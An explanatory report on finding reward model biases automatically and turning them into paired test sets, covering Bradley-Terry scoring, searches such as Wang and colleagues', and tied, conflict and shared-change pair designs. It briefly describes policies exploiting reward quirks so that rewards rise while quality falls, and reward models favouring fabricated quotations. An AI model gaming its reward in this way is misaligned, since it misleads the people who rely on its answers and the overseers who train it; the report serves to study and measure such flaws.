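# Turning automatically found reward model biases into paired test sets

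## What is a reward model bias, and what can a pair of responses reveal about it?

A reward model is a language model that outputs a number instead of text. It takes a prompt and a response, and the number estimates how good the response is. Developers build one by copying an existing language model, replacing its last layer with one that has a single numerical output, and training the copy on preference data. Each example in this data is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. The better response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so developers use the reward model to estimate them immediately for any response.

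Developers use these numbers mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and best-of-n selection. In RLHF, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without adjusting the policy.

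Whether a reward model is used to select answers or to train a policy, whatever raises the score becomes more common in what users read. Suppose a reward model adds a small bonus for bulleted lists, and a policy writes sixteen equally good answers to a question, three of them with lists. One of those three scores highest, so the user sees a list, although fewer than a fifth of the answers had one. The user would see a list even if only one of the sixteen had one. Training can have a larger effect than selection because it changes the policy itself. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *reWordBench* that policies exploit such quirks, so that rewards rise while quality falls.

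Like a reward model, an LLM judge evaluates responses. It is a language model, usually prompted and sometimes specially trained, that reads two responses and picks the better one. Researchers use judges to compare chatbots and to provide training signal. Much of the evidence on bias comes from studies of judges, so this report discusses both kinds of model.

### From preferences to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂ with rewards r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), the probability that y₁ is the preferred one is

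$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to every score would not change it, and a reward of 4.5 has no meaning on its own.

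Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the preference data. This loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, regardless of why people chose it. If chosen responses contain lists more often than rejected ones, a bonus for lists lowers the loss, at least until the model has found something more informative. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found such imbalances in 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train several widely used reward models. When only one of the two responses had a list-like structure, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they had picked it 54.4% of the time.

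The usual way to grade a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i^{\text{better}}) > r(x_i, y_i^{\text{worse}})\big]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Random guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first public benchmark of reward models, used this measure. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), mostly compares one correct response with three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. In both, a lead of a hundredth of a point counts as much as a lead of five points.

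### Bias and judgment error

A reward model can rank two responses wrongly for different reasons. One is a judgment error, where the model lacks the knowledge or reasoning to tell which response is better. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the square root of 36. One response gives 6, and the other gives 7 with the explanation that 7 times 7 is 36. A model that scores the second response higher has failed at arithmetic.

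In their example of bias, one response correctly states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11. The other states the reverse and cites an invented authority, the "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy (Vol. 4)". If a model ranks the second response higher because of the citation, it has a bias, which is a consistent preference for a feature that does not make a response better. (In this literature, "preferring" a response just means scoring or ranking it higher.) Such a feature is called a spurious attribute. Length, bold type, flattery and a confident tone can also be spurious attributes. These biases have persisted despite several rounds of attempted fixes. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user).

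That definition requires the spurious attribute to cause the error, which a single verdict cannot show. A model that picks the wrong decimal might have done so because it compared 11 with 9, not because of the citation. Testing the same pair without the citation can settle this. If the model ranks the pair correctly without the citation and wrongly with it, the citation made the difference. Zhou and colleagues therefore count only the pairs that a model ranked correctly before they introduced the spurious attribute, and report the share of those that it then got wrong. They also object to earlier benchmarks that counted mistakes like the square root as bias, since this confuses a lack of ability with a preference.

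Their results suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to bias. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, had accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% on the unaltered pairs. With spurious attributes added, the first lost 23.3% of its correct rankings and the second lost 11.4%.

In practice, though, bias is hard to separate from lack of knowledge. A citation can more easily sway a model that is uncertain about the arithmetic than one that is certain. Zhou and colleagues suspect that large general-purpose judges resist bias better partly because they have more knowledge. So a more capable model may well look less biased on a given set of questions while still having the same biases, which could reappear on harder questions.

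### Why ordinary test pairs mix quality with style

Checking which pairs a reward model gets wrong is not enough to reveal its biases, even with a large set of chosen and rejected responses, as RewardBench shows. It contains nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, covering chat, safety, code and mathematics. In one of its chat subsets, the chosen responses come from GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models available, and the rejected ones come from the much weaker Alpaca 7B. Reward models did very well on the chat section, and one reached 99.4%.

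It is hard to say what such a score measures, because answers from a stronger model are more often right but also tend to differ from a weaker model's answers in length, tone and layout. The main criticism of earlier benchmarks in *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is that a reward model could do well on them by recognising the style of powerful models.

Lambert and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. For another subset, they paired two models of unequal strength whose answers had almost the same average length (1,790 and 1,774 characters), and more than ten reward models still scored above 90%, so length did not explain the whole result. But individual pairs can still differ in length when the averages match, and matching the averages does not control for tone or format. The same researchers acknowledged that the format of the reasoning questions might contain spurious correlations,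 and Wu and colleagues later identified one. In every mathematics item, the chosen response puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the rejected response puts it under a heading that reads "Answer". A rule that picked the response with the box would get all 447 items right without checking the mathematics.

Models can readily learn regularities of this kind. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) rewrote preference data so that a difference in format or verbosity always went with the better answer. Every model trained on the fully altered data exceeded 99% accuracy on that data.

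RewardBench also has a harder chat section. Starling-RM-34B, a 34-billion-parameter reward model, scored 96.9% on the ordinary chat section but 31.3% on 134 pairs from the harder one, in which the rejected response is a competent answer to a slightly different instruction. Guessing would have given about 50%, so ignorance alone probably doesn't explain the result, and something in the rejected responses seems to have raised their scores. We can't tell the cause from these pairs. It could have been length, fluency, a favoured turn of phrase, or a systematic misreading of the instruction, which would be an error rather than a bias.

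One way to look for better pairs is to select them from existing data instead of writing new responses. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. It samples 1,000 pairs in which one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but the voter preferred the shorter one. A reward model that simply scores longer responses higher will fail on this set. But the two responses are still independent answers that differ in facts, emphasis and much else, so a wrong ranking may again come from bias or from error.

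### What a matched pair adds

A matched pair consists of two responses to one prompt, built to differ in one chosen feature and as little as possible otherwise. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain that this control is needed because a correlation across natural responses cannot separate features that occur together. High scores may go with lists, for example, but lists also go with length and detail.

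In a controlled comparison, Liu and colleagues gave a reward model three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box counts as both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct explanation, which names quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A second version replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", a different phenomenon, and scored 4.47. The third kept this mistake but added a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scored 4.66.

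The first two responses differ only in a word that determines whether the explanation is correct, and that word changed the score by 0.01. The last two share the same mistake and differ only in the added phrase, which raised the score by 0.19. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the scores imply a probability of a little over 54% that a person would prefer the longer wrong explanation to the correct one. Comparing only the correct version with the longest would have revealed the wrong ranking but not its cause. The middle version shows that the reward model is almost insensitive to the mistake and scores the response modestly higher for the extra phrase.

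This example covers only one prompt and one reward model. The added phrase makes the response slightly grander in tone as well as longer, so even here, calling the difference "length" is an interpretation.

### From an observation to a test

Automated searches for bias produce descriptions. For instance, *RewardExplainer* (2026) found six suspected biases in one reward model, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. A description such as "this model likes lists" is a useful lead, but nobody can score a model with it yet.

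Testing a described bias, such as a preference for lists, first requires choosing prompts, since a list suits a request for packing advice better than a request for a sustained argument. It also requires responses with and without lists that are otherwise alike, and a correct verdict for each pair. Those verdicts may show that the preference is not a fault. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the reward models they tested preferred the structured version of a response in 89.5% of cases. They also asked three people about each of 100 pairs, and on structure the models disagreed with the human majority only about 15% of the time, the lowest rate among the five features in the study. On vagueness and jargon, the models disagreed with the majority more than half the time. The human majority may not be the right standard, since people can favor lists too much as well, but without some standard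 there is no way to tell whether a preference is a fault. The correct verdict can also be a tie, because some pairs are designed to be equal in quality.

The last part of the test is a score. A reward model reads each response separately, so their order cannot affect the scores, but an LLM judge usually reads both in one prompt, where order can matter a great deal. When Zhou and colleagues moved the better response from first place to second, Qwen3-8B, a small open model acting as judge, reversed 45.8% of its correct verdicts. They also tested judges by adding a claim to the prompt that most people favour the worse response. They did not apply either test to reward models.

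A judge's score also depends on its prompt, not only on the model. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts on each judge, one asking for the best of four responses and one asking for a separate rating of each, and reported the higher result.

A reward model's scores show how far apart two responses are, as well as which one ranks higher. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the average lead of the better response fell from 9.15 to 8.54 points in one reward model after they added spurious attributes, and from 4.36 to 4.01 in another. Accuracy would miss part of this effect, because a lead can shrink without changing the ranking. These gaps can't be compared across models, because each model has its own scale. The study's overall bias percentages are also hard to compare between LLM judges and reward models, because they average twelve kinds of bias for the judges and only nine for the reward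 models. The 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1 as a judge and the 11.4% for the best reward models therefore summarise different sets of tests.

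## What does an automated search for biases deliver?

Most studies of bias test a list of features chosen in advance, such as length, flattery or bold type, so the resulting benchmarks cover only biases that somebody has already thought of. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead use a language model to read scored responses and propose features that may have raised the scores. They then test these proposals with experiments on the reward model and keep those that the experiments support. The search needs only the reward model's scores, not its internals or training data.

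### Two measurements of one attribute

Wang and colleagues define an attribute as a short description of a textual feature, such as "triple spaces between words", together with a rule that decides whether a given text has it. To measure its effect they use a rewriter, a language model that adds the attribute to a response and changes as little else as possible. Each edit gives a matched pair, with the attribute in one response (A=1) and not in the other (A=0). The bias strength of a reward model R is the average difference in score over prompts x and pairs i:

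$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[R(x, y^{i}_{A=1}) - R(x, y^{i}_{A=0})\big]$$

A positive R(A) means that the attribute raises the score, which it may deserve to do. The second measurement therefore comes from an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a cheap substitute for human opinion. The judge's verdict J is 1 if it picks the response with the attribute, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise, and its average is

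$$J(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[J(x, y^{i}_{A=1}, y^{i}_{A=0})\big]$$

An attribute counts as a bias of the reward model if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. This is a little narrower than the definition of bias used so far, because it leaves out features that make a response neither better nor worse. For example, ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 points with every rewriter, but it didn't count as a bias because J(A) was exactly 0.50. A benchmark builder might well want to keep this attribute anyway, since a closing pleasantry doesn't improve code.

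### From scored responses to a shortlist

The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, which Wang and colleagues wrote by hand. The topics include Python debugging, medical advice, dream interpretation and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory. A language model expands each topic into concrete scenarios and then into user prompts. Six open models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.

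Another language model then reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes features that might explain the order. Its instructions do not mention reward models or bias, because mentioning them might lead it to recite biases it had read about in training. The scores it sees are also reversed, so when it looks for faults that the low-scoring answers share, it is examining the answers that the reward model scored highly.

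In the main runs, this step produced 64 candidates per topic, which then went through five rounds of selection. In each round, the rewriter added every candidate attribute to a batch of answers. The search then computed R(A) and J(A), dropped the weakest candidates on each measure and kept those closest to the Pareto frontier, which consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. Before each later round, a language model wrote four variations of each surviving candidate. In total, the search tested 320 descriptions and kept ten.

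With 320 candidates, some will look good by luck. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the ten finalists on new prompts, using three rewriters from different companies, and required a significant result on each measure. They applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates under test. With ten candidates, a p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.1 and misses the threshold of 0.05. Usually between zero and five candidates per topic passed. They then removed near-duplicates by hand, along with attributes they did not consider undesirable, and ran a final test on unused prompts. That test used a threshold of 0.01, and the effect had to hold for at least two of the three rewriters.

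### What it found in a leading reward model

The target model (the reward model under investigation) was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. Seventeen candidates from 7 of the 20 topics reached the final test, and 10 were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows six of these 10. Each cell lists one value per rewriter, in the order GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast.

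| Attribute | Prompt topic | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 |
| Claim to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | 0.84, 0.95, 0.57 | 0.12, 0.11, 0.12 |
| Short explanations in brackets | The model's consciousness | 2.16, 1.47, 1.54 | 0.36, 0.39, 0.26 |
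| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical behaviour | 1.87, 1.57, 0.12 | 0.23, 0.57, 0.21 |

The triple-space bias began with a typo in one of the sampled answers on politics, which led the language model to propose spelling errors as a candidate. Adding spelling errors lowered the reward by 0.40 points on average, and a variation with repeated words lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing between words, raised it by 0.91 and led to triple spaces. A search that discarded every candidate with a negative R(A) would have dropped this series of variations in the first round.

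That supports refining candidates in several rounds. Wang and colleagues also compared their five-round search with a three-round version and a single-round version that tested all 320 candidates at once. The five-round search did best and the single-round version did worst, but they ran each version only once, so the evidence is weak.

The invented quotation shows that a search can also describe a bias too narrowly. In one pair, the user asks whether a newspaper printed a correction. The original response says that it can't provide information about specific articles, and the rewriter adds a denial from an editor-in-chief called Jane Doe. Wang and colleagues suspected that quotations were a special case, so they wrote a broader attribute by hand, which covers specific details about the made-up event that are false but not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points,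 about twice as much as adding a quotation, but the judge favoured the version with them only 15.6% of the time. A benchmark built from the original description would have tested only quotations and missed most of the problem.

Some of the other findings are harder to interpret. Many of the original responses are one-line refusals. In one pair on conspiracy theories, the original is "I can't help with that", and the second version adds advice to consult a mental health professional if the matter is distressing, which makes it more than three times as long. The reward model may score anything higher than a bare refusal, in which case the higher score has little to do with mental health. It is also debatable whether the added sentence makes the response worse. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little because the flaws are easy to see. That is convincing for triple spaces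 but less so for short explanations in brackets, where the judge picked the version containing them in roughly a third of comparisons.

Using three rewriters also helped rule out a candidate bias. Long, multi-sentence bullets in answers about TikTok ideas raised the reward by 6.37 points when GPT-5-mini did the rewriting, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 points with the other two. GPT-5-mini had done all the rewriting during the search, so the search probably selected for some of that model's habits as well as for the attributes.

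### The same attribute on different prompts

Before the main search, Wang and colleagues measured how seven formatting habits affected the reward on two sets of prompts. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of public datasets, turning a response into a list changed the reward by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it raised the reward by 2.30. Testing only on the broad mixture would have missed this effect. Bold type raised the reward on both sets (by 0.39 and 1.04), and emojis lowered it on both. Rewarding lists may be reasonable for instructions, and this check did not include the judge.

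The effect of triple spaces varies even more by topic, and here the preference can't be reasonable. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on all 20 topics. It was clearly positive on eleven, most strongly for conspiracy theories (2.37 points) and questions about the model's consciousness (2.31), and clearly negative on seven, most strongly for workplace emails (−3.68) and explanations of scientific concepts (−2.34). The plain average of the twenty figures is about 0.07, so a benchmark that spread triple-space pairs evenly over these topics would show almost no average effect, although the reward model responds strongly to the spacing on most of them.

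So a bias found by this kind of search describes how a particular reward model scores responses to a particular kind of prompt. If a benchmark builder keeps the description of the bias but drops the topic of the prompts, the resulting pairs may well show no preference, or the opposite one.

### What the search misses

The search also misses biases. The triple-space effect was larger on conspiracy theories and on consciousness than on politics, but only the politics search found it, presumably because the other two had no misspelled answer to start from.

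Wang and colleagues tested for such gaps by planting biases. They took an ordinary reward model and added a fixed bonus for one of three attributes: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, or lists. They used random noise to represent everything else that affects a score. The same reward model, with a penalty instead of the bonus, served as the judge. They then checked whether the first step of the search, which proposes candidates, named the planted attribute.

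The language model often named the planted attribute, even when the noise was far larger than the bonus. But if it names an opening "Sure" when the scores hold almost no trace of it, it is probably picking a feature that stands out in the text, or one it already associates with chatbots. All three planted attributes are familiar, so the test gives little evidence about whether the search would find a bias as strange as triple spaces. Each data point also comes from only ten trials.

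The frequency of the attribute mattered more. The proposal step did best when a fair share of the sampled answers had the attribute and a fair share lacked it. The step can't propose an attribute that none of the answers contain. The later variations matter for that reason, but the planted-bias test did not cover them. For the 13 topics where the search found nothing, there is no way to tell whether the reward model has no biases or the search missed them.

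### Training a model to explain scores

*RewardExplainer* trains a language model to name the features behind a score, so that it can explain new pairs without another search. The explainer reads a prompt and two responses that the target model has scored, and lists features that might account for the higher score. It first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. It then learns from the target model's reactions through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on pairs of better and worse outputs.

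The reactions come from two edits. A rewriter adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes the feature from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. An explanation passes only if both scores move as expected. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the explainer proposed that the reward model favours a direct answer at the start. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the lower-scoring response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Removing the direct answer from the higher-scoring response lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

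On 300 new pairs with three explanations each, both edits worked for 38% to 48% of explanations, depending on the target model and on which language model was the explainer. GPT-4o without special training scored 35% to 38%. Before the DPO stage, the explainers scored between 25% and 40%, so most of the improvement came from the feedback. The test is easy to pass, however, because a score change of any size in the right direction counts. If every edit moved the score up or down at random, about a quarter of explanations would pass.

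As a second measure, another language model read each explanation and guessed from it which response had the higher score. After DPO, it was right 82% to 92% of the time. Many explanations therefore described a real difference between the two responses and correctly indicated which one scored higher, but failed when the rewriter changed the feature. Either the reward model was not responding to that feature, or the rewriter made the edit badly. In both cases, it would be a mistake to build test pairs from the explanation alone.

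Most of these features are not biases, as the cattle example shows. To find the ones that are, *RewardExplainer* took 50 pairs per target model and kept an explanation only if both edits worked and the reward model's ranking of that pair differed from the human's. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the remaining explanations. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, the six results included repeating the user's details back to them, drifting into neighbouring topics, using needlessly firm wording and making up confidence figures.

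Human judgments are the standard here, which is an advantage over using a judge model, but people judged the original pair and not the feature. Someone may have rejected a response for a factual error while the reward model raised its score for firm wording, and we can't tell from that vote whether firm wording is bad. Wang and colleagues test this more directly, since their judge compares the same response with and without the attribute.

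*RewardExplainer* also may not have discovered all six biases independently. Three of them, padding, prestigious style and assertive wording, correspond to redundancy, prestige language and confidence, which were among the possible shortcuts listed in the prompt for GPT-4o's example explanations. The biases may all be real, but the explainer had been given hints about what to find.

The six descriptions did help repair the reward models. The researchers took ordinary preference pairs and had GPT-4o add one of the biases to the rejected response. They kept a pair if the chosen response was still better and did not have the bias. This left 528 to 811 pairs for each of three reward models. They then trained each model further on these pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs. As a control, they trained each model on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary.

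On the bias benchmark of Zhou and colleagues, RM-Mistral-7B rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, against 70.1% for the control, and FsfairX rose from 62.6% to 70.4%, against 65.1%. On RewardHackBench, another test of susceptibility to superficial tricks, both models gained about eight points, but the control gained more than half as much. A small Skywork model, the strongest of the three, gained about one point on each benchmark and beat the control by less than half a point. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of general judging ability, changed by less than two points for all three models.

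### Failures without a description, and descriptions without an experiment

A search can also look directly for responses that the reward model scores wrongly. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) does this with a method called REFORM, which steers a policy trained to give good answers. At each step, the method takes the policy's most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and picks one that keeps the reward low and the text fluent. The result should be a good answer with an undeservedly low score. For the reverse case, the method takes a policy trained on flipped preferences, which writes bad answers, and steers it towards a high reward.

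REFORM uses the reward model to guide the writing, so it can find failures that no list of attributes would suggest. In the experiments, it found both bad responses with high scores and good responses with low scores, while random edits and attribute-based prompts found the first kind but largely missed the second. Pathmanathan and Huang added such examples to the training data for two reward models, increasing it by about 10%. On average, the retrained models were more robust to padding, repetition and misspelling, but their accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by up to 1.7 percentage points.

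REFORM's output is incomplete as raw material for a bias benchmark, though. Pathmanathan and Huang state that the method finds failures but not the reasons for them, which would take further analysis of the examples to identify. The steered response is also a new text rather than a small edit of the original, so the two don't form a matched pair.

Concept discovery has the opposite gap. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) collected 27,734 existing response pairs with human votes and had three LLM judges vote on them too. They converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and took the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features at a time, to reduce these differences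 to 32 features. A language model described each feature from the five pairs where that feature was strongest, and another checked the description on 100 more pairs. Eighteen of the 32 descriptions passed.

The features reveal some differences between judges and people that few would have listed in advance. All three judges tended to favour responses built on concrete structures and measurable processes over ones that embrace uncertainty, while the human voters tended to prefer the opposite. On legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 favoured advice to sue or to install surveillance equipment less than the site's users did.

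But Wedgwood and colleagues did not edit any responses, so although their statistics control for length and the other 31 features, anything else that correlates with "concreteness" could still be responsible. They also left out prompts with an objectively correct answer, so for many of these differences it isn't clear that the judge is the one at fault. On the Reddit data, GPT-5.1 agreed with the users only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance, but it would be odd to treat upvotes as the correct verdict on legal advice.

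Searches of this kind can run without a target model. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for shortcuts in the preference pairs of RewardBench 2 and found that markdown headers helped predict the preferred response in the factuality section, and apologetic refusals helped predict it in the safety section. These shortcuts are properties of the test data, and only an experiment on a particular reward model can show whether it has learned them.

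Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, start instead with a policy that has already been trained. Their system compares responses from successive saved versions of the policy and describes objectives one at a time, choosing each to explain as much as possible of the reward that the earlier ones left unexplained. In one case, it showed that a policy was becoming more willing to discuss illegal acts. This method identifies what the policy actually learned, but it requires training the policy first.

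### What a benchmark builder receives

Of these methods, the search by Wang and colleagues comes closest to supplying a benchmark. For the bias toward triple spaces, it provides a description, the topic on which the bias appeared, and roughly 250 matched pairs from each rewriter. It also found that triple spaces raised the reward by 1.00 to 1.27 points, while a judge almost always picked the normal version.

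Benchmarks usually report how often a reward model ranks a pair wrongly, which the effect size does not measure. The 95% confidence interval around the 1.27 is ±0.30, which with about 250 pairs implies that the score differences have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. If the differences are normally distributed, the model scored the triple-spaced response lower, and so ranked the pair correctly, about 30% of the time. That would be a higher accuracy than a builder might expect on the pairs that revealed the bias.

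The correct verdicts are also provisional, since they come from one judge model and a manual check by the researchers. The prompts are synthetic, and all the results concern a single reward model. The search selected these attributes because that model responds to them, so a second model could do well on the same pairs and still have biases of its own.

The largest gap is that the two responses in each pair differ only in the attribute. The pairs therefore show that triple spaces raise a score, but not whether the increase is enough to put a wrong answer above a correct one. To test that, someone has to write a worse response with the attribute and compare it with a better response without it.

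## What kinds of test pairs can be made from a found bias, and how are they scored?

A benchmark builder can use the pairs from a search unchanged or combine the attribute with a difference in quality, and this choice determines what a wrong verdict means. The invented quotation can illustrate all four basic designs.

The table below uses the prompt from Wang and colleagues that asks whether a newspaper correction ran only online. The event is made up, so a good response declines to confirm it and a bad one confirms it. The responses in the table are illustrations, and the quotation in them is deliberately empty so that it fits both good and bad responses.

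| Design | Response 1 | Response 2 | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied pair | I can't confirm that. | I can't confirm that. Editor Jane Doe said, "Accuracy matters to us." | Tie |
| Same-style pair | I can't confirm that. | Yes, the correction ran only online. | Response 1 |
| Conflict pair | I can't confirm that. | Yes, the correction ran only online. Editor Jane Doe said, "Accuracy matters to us." | Response 1 |
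| Shared-change pair | I can't confirm that. (Then the same with the quotation.) | Yes, the correction ran only online. (Then the same with the quotation.) | Same order before and after |

### Tied pairs

In a tied pair, everything except the attribute stays fixed, so a consistent preference for one side is a preference for or against the attribute. The two usual measures are the ones from the search, the mean reward difference R(A) and the win rate J(A). A reward model also has a win rate if the response with the higher score counts as the winner. With dᵢ as the score of the response with the attribute minus the score of the one without it, the win rate is

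$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}[d_i>0] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[d_i=0]\Big)$$

An LLM judge gives no scores, so only the win rate applies to it. A model unaffected by the attribute has a mean difference of 0 and a win rate of 50%.

Reporting both the mean difference and the win rate for a reward model is useful because the mean alone doesn't show how much the effect varies. With GPT-5-mini as the rewriter, the invented quotation raised the reward by 1.29 points on average, but the confidence interval of ±0.44 implies a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the differences are normally distributed, the win rate was only about 64%, and the quotation lowered the score in the remaining pairs.

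A mean difference in points is also hard to interpret on its own. On the ordinary preference pairs of Zhou and colleagues, the same reward model scored the better response 9.15 points higher on average. The quotation's effect on the score is therefore about a seventh of the effect of a typical difference in quality. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts.

The quotation also shows how hard it is to write a true tie. In one of Wang and colleagues' pairs, the original response says that it can't verify whether an update to the video game Elden Ring let PlayStation and PC users play together. The rewritten version adds that the game's developer stated "No crossplay changes." That quotation is fabricated, and the judge model had good reason to pick the versions with quotations only 8% to 18% of the time. In such pairs, the response without the quotation is better,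 and the reward model should score it higher. A mean difference of zero is therefore a fault, as is a positive one.

### Same-style and conflict pairs

The two responses in a same-style pair differ in quality but not in presentation. For a bias toward quotations, either both responses contain the quotation or neither does, so the bias can't cause a wrong ranking. A wrong ranking is usually an error in judging quality. The score is ranking accuracy, as on an ordinary benchmark. RM-Bench includes such pairs, among others.

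In a conflict pair, the worse response has the attribute and the better one lacks it. The score is again ranking accuracy, but a wrong ranking can have two causes. The attribute may have outweighed the difference in quality, or the model may not have detected that difference and would have ranked the pair wrongly anyway. Conflict accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy on the same pairs before the attribute was added.

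*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) states a general form of this problem: in ordinary comparison data, response quality and the judge's preferences about presentation are perfectly confounded, so no amount of such data can separate them without a further assumption. Conflict pairs alone have the same limitation, because they measure only the quality gap minus the bonus for the attribute. Same-style pairs measure the quality gap by itself.

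Conflict pairs also fail to catch a model that penalises every quotation, including accurate and useful ones, because such a model scores very well on these pairs. Debiasing can easily produce this kind of model, since the training pairs in *RewardExplainer* were themselves conflict pairs, with the biased attribute always in the rejected response. Reversing some of the test pairs, so that the better response has the attribute, would expose a model that has learned to penalise it.

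### Shared-change pairs

In a shared-change pair, both responses undergo the same edit, and their order should stay the same. The usual score is the drop in accuracy:

$$\text{drop} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{before}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}$$

reWordBench works this way, with changes of wording that preserve the meaning. After the edit, a shared-change pair can look exactly like a same-style pair in which both responses contain the quotation. The difference is in the comparison. A same-style pair compares the model's ranking with the correct one, while a shared-change pair compares the ranking with the model's own earlier ranking.

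This design is a poor test for a bias that adds the same amount to every response. If the reward model adds 0.5 points to any response with a quotation, both scores rise by 0.5 and their order can't change, so the model passes every pair despite the bias. It fails only if the quotation raises one response's score more than the other's, for example if it adds two points to a confident false claim and nothing to a refusal. That may well happen with the invented quotation, since its effect varied so much from pair to pair.

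The edit therefore has to be applied to both responses in every pair it changes. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests reward models by adding "Sure, here is the response:" before both chosen and rejected responses with a probability of 0.3. If a benchmark makes that random choice separately for each response, 42% of the pairs will have the phrase in only one response. Half of those are conflict pairs, so the accuracy score mixes results from two test designs.

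### Counting the correct verdicts that flip

The bias percentages that Zhou and colleagues report for their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, are flip shares:

$$\text{flip share} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly before and wrongly after}}{\text{pairs ranked correctly before}}$$

The denominator separates bias from judgment error by including only the plain pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. If a model fails to detect that the correction never happened, it will tend to rank the plain pair wrongly, and the pair isn't counted.

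Similar measures without this condition are harder to interpret. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) uses a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the bias is added, so a judge that is wrong about every pair before and after gets a perfect score. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models, instead removes surface features such as formatting from the better response and records a flip whenever the edited response scores below the worse one. It does so even if the model had already ranked the pair wrongly before the edit, so a model that ranks many pairs wrongly appears to flip often.

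The flip share also has a weakness, because it includes verdicts that were correct only by luck. Suppose a judge tosses a coin for every verdict. Half of its verdicts are correct before the edit, and half of those become wrong afterwards, so its flip share is 50% even though it has no bias. The sign of such guessing is that just as many verdicts change from wrong to correct.

Zhou and colleagues report flips in both directions, including for the two Llama-based reward models with nearly equal accuracy and flip shares of 23.3% and 11.4%. For the first, 588 verdicts became wrong and 161 became correct. For the second, 288 became wrong and 243 became correct, a difference that is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). Over all 3,004 pairs, accuracy fell by a net 14.2 percentage points for the first model and 1.5 for the second. Judged by flip share, the first model seems twice as biased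 as the second, but its net drop in accuracy is more than nine times as large.

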